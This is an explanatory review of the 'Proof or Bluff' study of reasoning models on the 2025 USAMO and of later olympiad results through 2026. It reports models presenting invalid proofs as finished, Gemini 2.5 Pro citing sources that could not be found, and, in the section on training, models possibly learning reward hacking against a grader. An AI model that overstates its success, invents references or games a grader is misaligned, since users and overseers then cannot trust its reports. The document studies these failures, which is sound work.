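# "Proof or Bluff" as evidence in the debate over AI reasoning, 2025 to 2026

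## What the paper tested and what it found

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. By early 2025, the best of these models matched strong human contestants in mathematics competitions where only the final number counts. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reported how such models performed when asked to write proofs for the six problems of that month's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All six models in the first version of the paper earned less than 5% of the points, and they consistently presented their failed proofs as finished. People soon cited both findings in a wider debate over whether such models reason and whether what they write can be trusted.

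### Answers and proofs

AI developers often report scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can check these final answers, which makes the benchmark easy to grade. The AIME is also the qualifying round for the USAMO, where contestants write full arguments for six problems and graders award up to 7 points for each, 42 in all.

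A correct answer is weaker evidence than a correct proof. In Floris van Doorn's chat thread *Proof or Bluff* (2025), on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard passed on his colleague Daniel Litt's remark that guessing the answer to a hard problem is sometimes much easier than proving it. In Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO, for example, contestants take the binomial coefficients for some n, raise each to the power k, add them up and divide by n + 1. They must find every k for which the result is a whole number for all n. The answer is all even k, and anyone who works through small cases will soon suspect it. Alibaba's model QwQ-32B reached that answer in at least one of its four attempts, but its average score on the problem was 0.0 out of 7.

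### The procedure

The authors belong to MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on newly released competitions. Using new problems helps guard against contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or their solutions. The project's paper *MathArena* (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 contest than the adjustment predicted. For the USAMO, the team gave the models the problems within hours of their release.

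The team told each model in the prompt that human judges would grade its answer, that it should include all steps of the proof, and that "It does not suffice to merely state the result." The prompt did not offer models the option of saying that they had found no proof. The OpenAI models ran at their highest reasoning setting. Each model attempted each problem four times and the team averaged the scores, so one good proof in four attempts earned a quarter of the credit.

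Two of four expert judges graded each solution independently. Competitions rarely publish their marking schemes, so the judges wrote their own. In Problem 1, contestants fix two positive integers, k and d, and must show that for every sufficiently large odd n, all the digits of n^k in base 2n are greater than d. (With n = 11 and k = 3, n^k is 1331, and its digits in base 22 are 2, 16 and 11.) The scheme gave 1 point for a formula that gives each digit, 3 for rearranging the formula into a form that can be bounded, and 2 for showing that the digit in position i is at least n/2^i, rounded down. The last point was for choosing a large enough minimum value of n and proving that n^k has at most k digits. A model that wrote down the first formula and then asserted the conclusion would get 1 point out of 7.

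Petrov and colleagues sorted the errors into four classes:

- **Logic.** The argument makes a leap that nothing supports. On Problem 2, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet proved a statement for one index and then asserted it for all of them.
- **Assumption.** The argument rests on something unproven or false. On Problem 4, OpenAI's o3-mini silently took a point C to lie outside a certain circle. The task was to prove that C is the midpoint of a chord of that circle, which puts it inside.
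- **Creativity.** The whole strategy is wrong. Problem 3 is a game between Alice and Bob, and o3-mini and most other models argued that Bob wins. Alice does.
- **Algebra and arithmetic.** On Problem 5, DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, computed a sum as 1,894,391 when the true value is 3,395,016, and so ruled out k = 4. The eight terms of that sum come in equal pairs, so an odd total was impossible from the start.

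### The scores, version by version

People who cite "Proof or Bluff" sometimes give different numbers because later versions covered more models. The first version, dated 27 March 2025, covered OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-pro, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The "under 5%" figure comes from these models' 144 attempts.

Google had released a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two days earlier. By 2 April a participant in van Doorn's thread had reported that it scored 25% on the same test. Petrov and colleagues posted revised versions on 6, 9 and 30 April, and the abstract of the last one names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only model with a non-trivial score. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came next. The version that Petrov and colleagues presented at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) covers eleven models, and its abstract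 says none scored above 30%. An updated DeepSeek-R1, released on 28 May, scored highest, with 12.6 points out of 42.

The figures below compare results on the two kinds of test. They come from *MathArena*, which appeared in May, before the updated DeepSeek-R1 was added to the list.

| Model | AIME 2025 (% correct) | USAMO 2025 (points of 42) | USAMO 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 10.1 | 24 |
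| o3 | 89.2 | 9.2 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 91.7 | 8.1 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 70.0 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | not listed | 2.0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 53.3 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.8 | 1.2 | 3 |
| o1-pro | not listed | 1.2 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 86.7 | 0.9 | 2 |

The contrast is starkest in the bottom row, where o3-mini was within a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the AIME but came last on the USAMO. Some drop was to be expected, since the USAMO is a much harder contest. The median human contestant scored 15 points, or about 36%, though according to *MathArena*, everyone who sits the USAMO has already done well on the AIME. The gap between a model's two percentages therefore reflects both the difficulty of the problems and the demand for proof, and the test can't separate them.

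In the workshop version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 of 42 points, or about 25%. Ten of those points came from Problems 1 and 4, by custom the easiest on each of the contest's two days. On the other four problems combined, it averaged 0.3 points out of 28, or about 1%. OpenAI's newer models showed much the same pattern in May. o3 earned 8.4 of its 9.2 points on Problems 1 and 4, and o4-mini earned all 8.1 of its points there. The models that arrived that spring had therefore made real progress on the two easiest problems but almost none on the rest.

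Some models produced valid proofs for Problem 4, the geometry problem. In the workshop version, judges accepted 9 of the 44 attempts as correct. All nine used lengthy algebra without any geometric insight, which Petrov and colleagues consider a weakness because such methods rarely carry over to harder problems.

### Failed proofs presented as finished

The "bluff" in the title means presenting an invalid or incomplete proof as a finished one, not necessarily with intent to deceive. In the first version, the authors remarked that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, whereas "all evaluated LLMs consistently claimed to have solved the problems". Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2025) made that sentence central to their case against the models in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*. The workshop version softens the claim slightly to "almost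 always" and notes two attempts in which o3 conceded that it had no solution. Those two were less than 1% of the 264 attempts (eleven models, each with four attempts at six problems).

That rate is striking, but the comparison with people is less rigorous than it looks. The team graded no human scripts and relied instead on a general observation about contestants. The models were also answering a prompt that demanded a complete proof.

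Not every bluff looked polished. Problem 6 requires a proof that cupcakes can be distributed fairly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking started one approach after another, wrote "Further investigation is needed", and then gave its final answer as "Yes", although the problem contains no yes-or-no question.

"Proof or Bluff" traces several oddities in the models' answers to the way developers train them. Final-answer tests usually have a model put its result in a box so that a program can find it. The USAMO prompt contained no instruction about boxes, but models still used them. QwQ-32B correctly concluded that the answer to Problem 5 was all even integers, then reasoned that the problem required a boxed answer and settled on 2, while noting that this was not strictly correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro once put an entire proof in a box.

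The models also tended to check a few small cases and conclude that the pattern held in general. Problem 2 requires a proof about every polynomial of a certain kind. Flash Thinking picked one convenient polynomial, with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, showed that the claim held for it, and concluded that it held for all of them. This shortcut often works when only a final numerical answer is graded, but a proof must show that the claim holds in every case.

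Gemini 2.5 Pro also invented sources. All four of its attempts at Problem 6 cited works that Petrov and colleagues could not find, including a supposed 2021 paper with an emoji in its title. The lemma it attributed to that paper nearly restates the problem, without the condition that each group of cupcakes be consecutive, so the model used the citation in place of a proof. Petrov and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to work with internet access and, without it, produced text that resembled a reference.

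Clear presentation did not predict correctness. The judges found the solutions from o3-mini and o1-pro among the clearest, but those two models had some of the lowest scores in the test.

### Automated graders and the limits of the test

Human marking is slow, so the team also tried using language models as judges. Each judge received the problem, the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of how to grade it. The judges inflated scores by a factor of up to 22, enough to turn 2% into 44%, so an automated version of the experiment could have missed the main result. The team also tested whether the judges treated solutions from OpenAI's models differently from the others. They shuffled the labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce, and found a bias in o4-mini.

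Because the test relied on people, it had only six problems, which makes the ranking uncertain. *MathArena* reports that only Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 could be placed in the top three with 95% confidence, and that the bottom seven of its ten models were indistinguishable. DeepSeek-R1's finish above Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore not evidence that it was the better model. The low level of the scores is more certain than their order, at least for this one contest. MathArena ran a similar test on the International Mathematical Olympiad that July.

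The results for the models added later have weaknesses that those for the original six do not. The judges graded the later models without full anonymity. Some of these models also came out after the problems were public, which MathArena flags on its leaderboard as a contamination risk. The updated DeepSeek-R1, which has the highest score of all, came out about ten weeks after the contest.

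## How skeptics used the result and how others answered in spring 2025

Nine days after the first version of "Proof or Bluff" appeared, New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis and cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, published *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*. They used the result mainly as evidence that people shouldn't trust what these models write. Other readers drew different lessons from it about formal proof checkers, forecasts of AI progress and how developers train their models.

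### Whether models can tell that they have failed

Davis and Marcus worried that the models never gave up on a problem and instead presented flawed proofs with confidence. A user can easily accept such an answer without checking it. They wrote that getting AI systems to answer "I don't know" was one of the most important unsolved problems in the field. They didn't consider the low scores shameful, since many professional mathematicians also have to work hard at olympiad problems.

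The essay also said that no AI had scored above 5%. That was true of the six models it listed, but participants in van Doorn's thread had been discussing Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25% score since 2 April, three days before the essay. The omission made the best models look weaker than they were. It matters less to the argument about trust, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also presented failed proofs as finished and supported some of them with invented citations.

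In an update, Davis and Marcus pointed to a second study, *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), which had directly tested whether models can recognize a bad proof. The researchers took olympiad problems that models had answered incorrectly, found a correct solution to each on a contest mathematics website, and asked five models to label every solution correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 48% of the correct solutions and 43% of the wrong ones. OpenAI's o1 accepted 31% of the correct solutions and 39% of the wrong ones. The researchers then showed the models pairs of solutions and told them that exactly one in each pair was right. The models picked the right one between 46% and 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

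Those five models did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the USAMO prompt had given models no explicit way to concede. Davis and Marcus wrote that they had yet to see evidence that any prompt could get a model to give up. *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, published that spring in the newsletter Lemmata, was a small test of whether one could. Its author gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the twelve problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the 2025 USAMO, and asked it to end with "A complete proof was not found" if it couldn't prove the statement rigorously. When the model didn't concede, the author pasted its solution into a fresh session and asked whether the proof had significant gaps. The author repeated the procedure with o3-mini, then tried Gemini on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

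| Model and problems | Correct proofs | Failed proofs | Conceded at once | Caught on review | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, IMO 2024 and USAMO 2025 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| o3-mini, same problems | 1 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Putnam 2024 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Neither model conceded a problem that it had solved. The numbers are small, and the one person who did all the grading warned of possible mistakes on the Putnam. Even so, o3-mini conceded almost half of its failures here, after conceding none in the USAMO test, so the original prompt probably accounts for some of the bluffing. It doesn't account for all of it, because Gemini still presented six of its nine failed proofs as complete the first time. A user who didn't ask for a review would have seen all six.

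### Better prompts

Two people defended the models on the social network X. One of them, the AI researcher Lucas Nestler, accused Petrov and colleagues of faking their results and posted a proof of Problem 2 that he said came from o3. Davis and Marcus found that this proof was also invalid, and wrote that its error was fairly obvious to a trained mathematician once someone pointed it out. They thought Nestler had shown how easily a plausible proof can fool a reader. One invalid proof is weak evidence of how o3 would have scored overall, but Petrov and colleagues later ran o3 on Problem 2 four times, and it averaged 0.0 points out of 7.

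Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, raised a more serious objection, that better prompts would have produced better results. Davis and Marcus agreed that careful prompting often helps on reasoning tasks, and gave three answers:

- **The burden of proof.** Anyone who expects better prompts to work should show that they do. Developers had already designed these models for complex reasoning, and had probably given them hidden instructions to work carefully.
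- **Ordinary users.** Specialists may learn how to coax a model, but hundreds of millions of other people won't. High school contestants don't need anyone to tell them to think hard. If a better prompt did raise the scores, it would be evidence for the models' mathematical ability and against their judgment about what a task requires.
- **False claims of success.** A model that solves more problems may still claim to have solved the ones it got wrong.

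The second answer doesn't address Bryan's objection, which was about what the models could do. A fair test of that uses the best available prompt. The first answer is stronger, because the USAMO prompt already required a complete proof.

The Lemmata author worked through the first three USAMO problems with o3-mini to find out how much help it needed. On Problem 1, pointing out weaknesses in its argument was enough to get a valid proof. Problem 2 took two substantial hints, and on Problem 3 the author had to supply all the main ideas. That August, in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the same author wrote that models like o3-mini had seemed to have much of the "raw material" for solving many of these problems. But this kind of coaching goes well beyond prompting, because someone who can point to the weak step in a proof already understands the problem better than the model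 does.

### The case for a formal checker

Mathematicians and models can write formal proofs in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. In the Lean community's thread, van Doorn wrote that the USAMO result supported his existing view that complicated mathematical reasoning needs a trusted verifier. Kevin Buzzard agreed. He had found language models' answers to the December Putnam "abysmal", whereas Google DeepMind had used Lean to get a respectable score on the 2024 IMO, where its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems. Davis and Marcus also contrasted language models with these systems, which they said may fail to find a proof but can't produce an incorrect one.

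The comparison with DeepMind is loose. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, AlphaProof had several days for problems that contestants must finish in two sessions of four and a half hours, and it can only do mathematics. Petrov and colleagues didn't test any model with access to Lean, so their result can't show how much a proof checker would have helped. Van Doorn wasn't sure how strong his argument was, since new techniques might greatly improve models that write in ordinary language.

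Joseph Myers made a better argument for proof checkers in the same thread, one that didn't depend on the scores. If an AI produced a long prose solution to an unsolved problem, checking it would take people a great deal of work. Even if one version of a model eventually became known for reliable proofs, the next version might not be as reliable. A formal proof avoids that problem, but Buzzard noted that there was too little Lean code to train models on.

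Oliver Nash also favored proof checkers but warned against reading too much into the USAMO results. He wrote that the problems are so hard that there is "not much room for a signal," and that many capable mathematicians who had never trained for olympiads would also do dismally. The test couldn't statistically separate the models at the bottom of the ranking, which supports his point about the signal. He also thought the models were clearly doing some sort of reasoning.

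Jireh Loreaux regularly gave models an easier test, asking them to prove the standard textbook theorem that a metric space is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges within the space. The proof must appear many times in their training data, yet they had always failed. When Kim Morrison tried it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a false statement about open sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on a second theorem and, when Morrison asked it to prove that theorem, relied on the first. Loreaux argued that a model able to reason would at least recognize a valid proof it had seen thousands of times. Andy Jiang replied that this was a failure of memory, much like a person trying to recall a proof, and was weaker evidence about their reasoning. On 17 April another participant posted a proof by the newly released o4-mini that appeared to be correct.

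Jiang also suggested a different way to run the USAMO test. A model would attempt each problem about 500 times and rate its confidence in each proof, and only the proof it rated highest would be graded. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a statement on each try, and the tries are independent, then 500 tries will include at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time. This calculation is too generous because the tries are far from independent. Petrov and colleagues found that a model often repeated the same wrong strategy in all four of its attempts. The model must also pick out its one good proof from hundreds of bad ones, and the models that Mahdavi and colleagues tested could barely pick the good proof out of two. Jiang saw that his method depended on this ability, and proposed measuring how often a model recognizes that it has failed.

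### Forecasts of AI progress

The result also came up in a forum discussion of an essay that argued for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, by 2030. The essay had cited FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with final answers. Earlier models could solve almost none, but in December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25%. A commenter said the essay should also mention how badly models had done on the USAMO, but acknowledged that Petrov and colleagues had tested o3-mini, not o3.

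The essay's author, who had published it before the USAMO result came out, replied that leaving out o3 mattered, and that o3-mini's poor olympiad result was unsurprising since it had scored only about 10% on FrontierMath. The author added that grading proofs instead of answers probably explained part of the gap, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reportedly scored about 20%.

The FrontierMath numbers didn't really support this reply. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from earlier that March, explained that Epoch AI had measured o3-mini at 11%, while OpenAI had reported 32% for the same model when it could run Python code. The 32% was higher than OpenAI's figure for o3, and the essay had compared scores from different setups. A direct test on the USAMO later supported the reply anyway, with o3 earning about ten times as many points as o3-mini.

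That forum post is also the best evidence for the commenter's broader point. Its author, a former IMO silver medalist, had asked FrontierMath's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, about o3's 25% score on the benchmark. Glazer expected o3 to "crush the IMO", but the author knew of no recent IMO problem that o3-mini, which had a similar FrontierMath score, could solve. o3-mini also repeatedly failed a Hungarian contest problem about a jumping grasshopper that four ninth graders and an eighth grader had solved. Glazer later said that OpenAI had let its models reason for far longer than ordinary users could, which may explain part of the difference.

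The USAMO result is a good reason to give final-answer tests less weight in a forecast, but a weaker reason to reject short timelines. A forecast depends mostly on how fast models improve, and one contest in March could only measure their ability at the time.

### Training on final answers

Another explanation for the low scores was that developers hadn't trained the models to write proofs. Lemmata's *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, written after OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April, made this case with an example from Problem 2 of the USAMO.

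The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n, with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every divisor of P of degree k has at least one zero coefficient. Contestants must prove that P has a nonreal root.

Most people start by reducing the problem to the case n = k + 1. Suppose all the roots of P are real. Pick any k + 1 of them, and let Q be the polynomial with exactly those roots. Any divisor of Q also divides P, so every degree-k divisor of Q still has a zero coefficient. If that leads to a contradiction for Q, the proof is done.

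After the reduction, apart from constant multiples, Q has exactly k + 1 divisors of degree k, one for each root that can be left out. Their first and last coefficients can't be zero, which leaves k − 1 positions for a zero coefficient. Two of the divisors must therefore have a zero in the same position. Comparing them shows that removing both left-out roots from Q leaves a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row, which is impossible if its roots are all real and different.

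The author considered the first step a routine observation of the kind that comes up all the time in an algebra class. But none of the models that MathArena tested found it. Dozens more attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also failed, as did a prompt that asked only for as many useful observations as possible. When the author described the step and asked whether it made sense, o4-mini correctly explained why it did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come close to a later part of the argument. In the attempt that Petrov and colleagues reproduce, it compared two divisors with a zero in the same position, then generalized from one index to all of them without justification.

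Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. For a problem with a short final answer, the reward is simply 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Proofs are harder to score because they leave out routine details, and a small gap may be harmless or fatal. A developer could train a second model to imitate human graders, but the first model might then learn to write whatever the grader scores highly, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek's developers gave this as their reason for not using such a grader when they trained R1. The Lemmata author suspected that some models had learned to bluff this way, and suggested rewarding them, as an olympiad marking scheme does, for specific steps such as the reduction to n = k + 1, which a model can't easily fake.

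The author acknowledged that the step in the example might be harder to find than it looks, or that a better prompt might produce it. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, an unreleased mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved Problem 2.

Mahdavi and colleagues provide broader support for the training explanation. Seven evaluators, all former olympiad medalists or trained at the doctoral level, graded models' solutions to 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023. Depending on the model, between 0% and 3.8% of the solutions were correct, even though the problems had been public for years. On problems with a final answer, DeepSeek-R1 got the answer right 63.2% of the time, but none of the solutions with correct answers was a valid proof. o3-mini got the answer right 48.3% of the time, and about one in seven of those solutions was valid.

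Models more often generalized from a few cases when a problem had a final answer, and more often invented facts or asserted steps without justification when it asked only for a proof. Mahdavi and colleagues suspected that rewards for correct final answers had encouraged the invented facts.

This pattern fits the training explanation but doesn't prove it. A proper test would involve training one copy of a model on proofs, leaving another unchanged and comparing the two, which neither Mahdavi and colleagues nor the Lemmata author did. Soon after the USAMO results came out, the Lemmata author used the explanation to predict that the next generation of reasoning models, with more computing power and direct training on proofs, would score between 14 and 28 of the 42 points.

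## How later olympiad scores changed the reading

In July 2025, MathArena tested public models on that year's IMO, which, like the USAMO, has six proof-based problems worth 42 points. None scored high enough for a bronze medal. Days later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores on the same problems for unreleased systems, and a year later several systems had full marks. These results disproved any general claim that language models can't write olympiad proofs, but the tests differ in ways that make the scores hard to compare.

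### Public models at the 2025 IMO

Each USAMO attempt had been a single proof. For the IMO, the *MathArena* team had each model write 32 proofs of a problem and choose one through a knockout tournament, in which the model itself judged two proofs at a time. Human judges graded only the winning proof. The team repeated this four times per problem and averaged the scores.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 13.3 points. o3 scored 7.0, o4-mini scored 6.0, xAI's Grok 4 scored 5.0, and the updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.9. A bronze medal required 19 points. The team later added GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, and it scored 16.0.

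Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13.3 points were a small gain over the roughly 10 it had earned on the USAMO, and the tournament may account for the difference. One judge looked through some of the discarded proofs, found many of them very weak, and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection step. If that is right, these models could often tell a better proof from a worse one, which the five models in Mahdavi and colleagues' study could barely do. The selection was also expensive, with Gemini's 24 submitted proofs costing about $430.

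### Two gold-level scores

OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced his company's result on 19 July, and Google DeepMind announced its own on 21 July. Each system solved Problems 1 to 5 and earned no points on Problem 6, for a total of 35, exactly the gold cutoff. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language. DeepMind's 2024 systems had needed experts to translate the problems into Lean, then days of computing. Its 2025 system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, worked from the official problem text within the contestants' time limit.

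Google and OpenAI had their proofs graded differently. Only Google officially entered the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, wrote that IMO coordinators had marked DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI had three former IMO medalists grade each proof independently and settle the scores by unanimous agreement, according to Wei's announcement, reproduced in the forum post *openai claims imo gold medal*. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's system worked in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, without tools or internet access.

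In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), one of that year's problem-setters and graders called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". The grader argued that consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from submitting proofs through channels that the whole IMO leadership has endorsed. The dispute is more about the word "official" than the score. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points, and both companies published their proofs for anyone to check.

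Neither company disclosed much about how its system worked. DeepMind said that Deep Think explored several solutions in parallel. The company also said it had trained the model further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems. OpenAI mentioned only new general-purpose techniques. DeepMind's description fits the view that earlier models had failed partly because nobody had trained them to write proofs, but it can't confirm this because DeepMind changed several things at once.

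The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that unless someone other than the competing teams controls the test, "one should be wary of making apples-to-apples comparisons" between models, or between models and students. His warning applies directly to the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13.3 points and Deep Think's 35, since the graders, the training and probably the amount of computing differed. It applies less to the ranking within MathArena's test, where one outside team put every model through the same procedure.

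### Reactions to the gold-level scores

Davis and Marcus, who had used the USAMO result against the models in April, called the new scores "awfully impressive" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025). They agreed that both systems were much stronger than anything MathArena had tested. Their doubts were now about whether the same techniques would work on other kinds of problems. They saw little reason to assume so, because neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier ones.

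Davis and Marcus also compared the proofs. On Problem 2, Deep Think gave a classical geometric argument, while OpenAI's system turned the problem into more than 300 lines of algebra. OpenAI's proofs were informal and clipped, with reassurances that read as if the system were talking to itself. Davis and Marcus took this style as a strong sign that the system wasn't simply a standard language model, which made them doubt that it would be as widely useful as one. Style is weak evidence for that. Epoch AI's August essay noted the same clipped phrasing but suggested that it probably didn't matter much, because the logic was perfectly human-like.

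In *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (Scientific American, 2025), Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, objected to comparing AI systems with students. She wrote that the systems often generate many solutions and submit the best, which is like letting several students work separately and then choose one answer to hand in. She also quoted Dolinar's statement that the IMO could not validate the systems' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped.

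Riehl's objection is a good reason not to rank the systems among the contestants. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they can write correct proofs, provided that the system itself chooses which proof to submit. Riehl also wrote that the public models in MathArena's test produced no completely correct solutions. According to Epoch AI's essay, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3 in at least one of its four attempts.

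That essay argued that the gold-level scores revealed little about what AI could do. It cited difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and Problem 6 at 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below. In May, Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30, so solving five easier ones was no surprise, and failure on the "brutal" Problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

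Problem 1 is an example of what the author meant. It concerns the grid points (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. These points form a triangle with n points on each side. Contestants must cover all the points with n different lines and find every possible number of "sunny" lines, meaning lines not parallel to any side of the triangle.

When n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle's boundary has 3n − 3 points, and a line that doesn't run along a side meets at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n boundary points, which is fewer than 3n − 3 when n is greater than 3. Removing the line along the side, together with its points, leaves the same problem for n − 1 with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, which is small enough to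 analyze directly.

No public model in MathArena's July test solved this problem. The gold-level systems did, but they needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution covers in a sentence. The Epoch AI author guessed that these systems lacked spatial intuition and made up for it with more thinking time.

The argument is persuasive about the hardest problems AI could solve, but the USAMO scores were averages over four attempts, so they also measured reliability. Five complete proofs in a single submission are a large improvement in reliability. The Epoch AI author agreed that the systems' reliability was a real accomplishment.

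The public version was less reliable. Google reported that the Deep Think model it released scored 61% on the 2025 IMO, against 83% for the one that won gold, as Epoch AI noted in a later comparison that put AIME, USAMO and IMO problems on one difficulty scale. Epoch AI also gave the released model two hard problems from the 2024 IMO, ten times each, and it solved neither.

### What better procedures could add

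Just before publishing their July essay, Davis and Marcus came across a report by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang. Huang and Yang had used a multi-step procedure and carefully written prompts to get Gemini 2.5 Pro, without further training, to solve the same five IMO problems as the gold-level systems. For two of the problems, their prompts included problem-specific hints.

When Kevin Bryan objected that better prompts would have raised the USAMO scores, Davis and Marcus asked for a demonstration. Huang and Yang later provided much of that demonstration. Even without the two problems that needed hints, their three full solutions would be worth 21 points, enough for bronze and well above the 13.3 that MathArena measured for the same model. But Huang and Yang chose the procedure and reported the result themselves, and Epoch AI cautioned that nobody had independently verified it.

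The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison on the 2026 IMO. AutoFyn's developers ran each of five models both in its provider's coding agent and in AutoFyn, which manages a model's work on long tasks. A proof earned 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any essential step was missing. A different AI model audited each run, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits.

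With AutoFyn, GLM 5.2's average score rose from 20.7 to 32.0, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem with or without AutoFyn. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs with either kind of software. AutoFyn's developers were testing their own product, but the pattern is informative because the models didn't change. Better procedures greatly raised scores on problems within a model's reach but didn't help the weaker models with Problem 3, which was beyond them.

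Bryan was therefore right that a low score can reflect the procedure as well as the model. It is less clear whether the procedure explains the March 2025 scores, because the first version of "Proof or Bluff" tested six models that didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the six, o3-mini, had needed someone to supply all the main ideas for USAMO Problem 3.

### From under 5% to full marks

The best comparison with the original result comes from the same team, MathArena. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO, about 40 of 42 points. A year earlier, the best model available before the contest had scored just under 5%. GPT-5.5 reached 98.2%, although OpenAI released it after the problems were public. Even Step 3.5 Flash, the weakest of the seven models in the team's summary, scored 44.6%.

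MathArena also changed how it graded. Three language models marked each solution, and people then reviewed all the solutions. In 2025, automated judges had inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. This time the combined model grades were within a percentage point of the final ones for each of the three models the team compared. Individual judges were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have given Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66.1%, but its final score was 47.0%. People reviewed solutions that the models had already marked, which may partly explain the close agreement.

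Evidence from outside graders supports the same conclusion. The organizers of the 2025 Putnam let MathArena submit AI solutions to their official jury. A year after the answers that had dismayed Kevin Buzzard, DeepSeek's best entry scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that the Chinese company RedNote's model dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO. RedNote said it had sent the model's solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), in *Наздогнав людей*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

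Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports full marks and describes the test in more detail. The model wrote four proofs for each of the six problems without tools, and a panel of three AI models accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one proof per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave all six full marks. The human grading matters because two of the three AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had been too generous in MathArena's test, although Anthropic required all three to agree. Contamination is unlikely, since the model's knowledge ends in May 2026 and the contest took place in July.

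Nvidia's Nemotron system, which officially entered the 2026 IMO, provides a check on such internal grading. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the IMO's graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, while its developers' two automated estimates had both been about 32. An error of two points could change a medal, but it is too small to explain a rise from 2 points to 42.

| Contest and system | Computing effort | Graders | Points of 42 |
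|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025, six original models | One proof per attempt | Human judges for MathArena | Under 2.1 |
| IMO 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of 32 proofs per attempt | Human judges for MathArena | 13.3 |
| IMO 2025, OpenAI's unreleased model | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former IMO medalists | 35 |
| IMO 2025, advanced Deep Think | Parallel solutions within the time limit | IMO coordinators | 35 |
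| USAMO 2026, GPT-5.4 | "xhigh" reasoning setting | Three AI models, then human review | 40.0 |
| IMO 2026, Nemotron | 707 million tokens in total | Official IMO graders | 30 |
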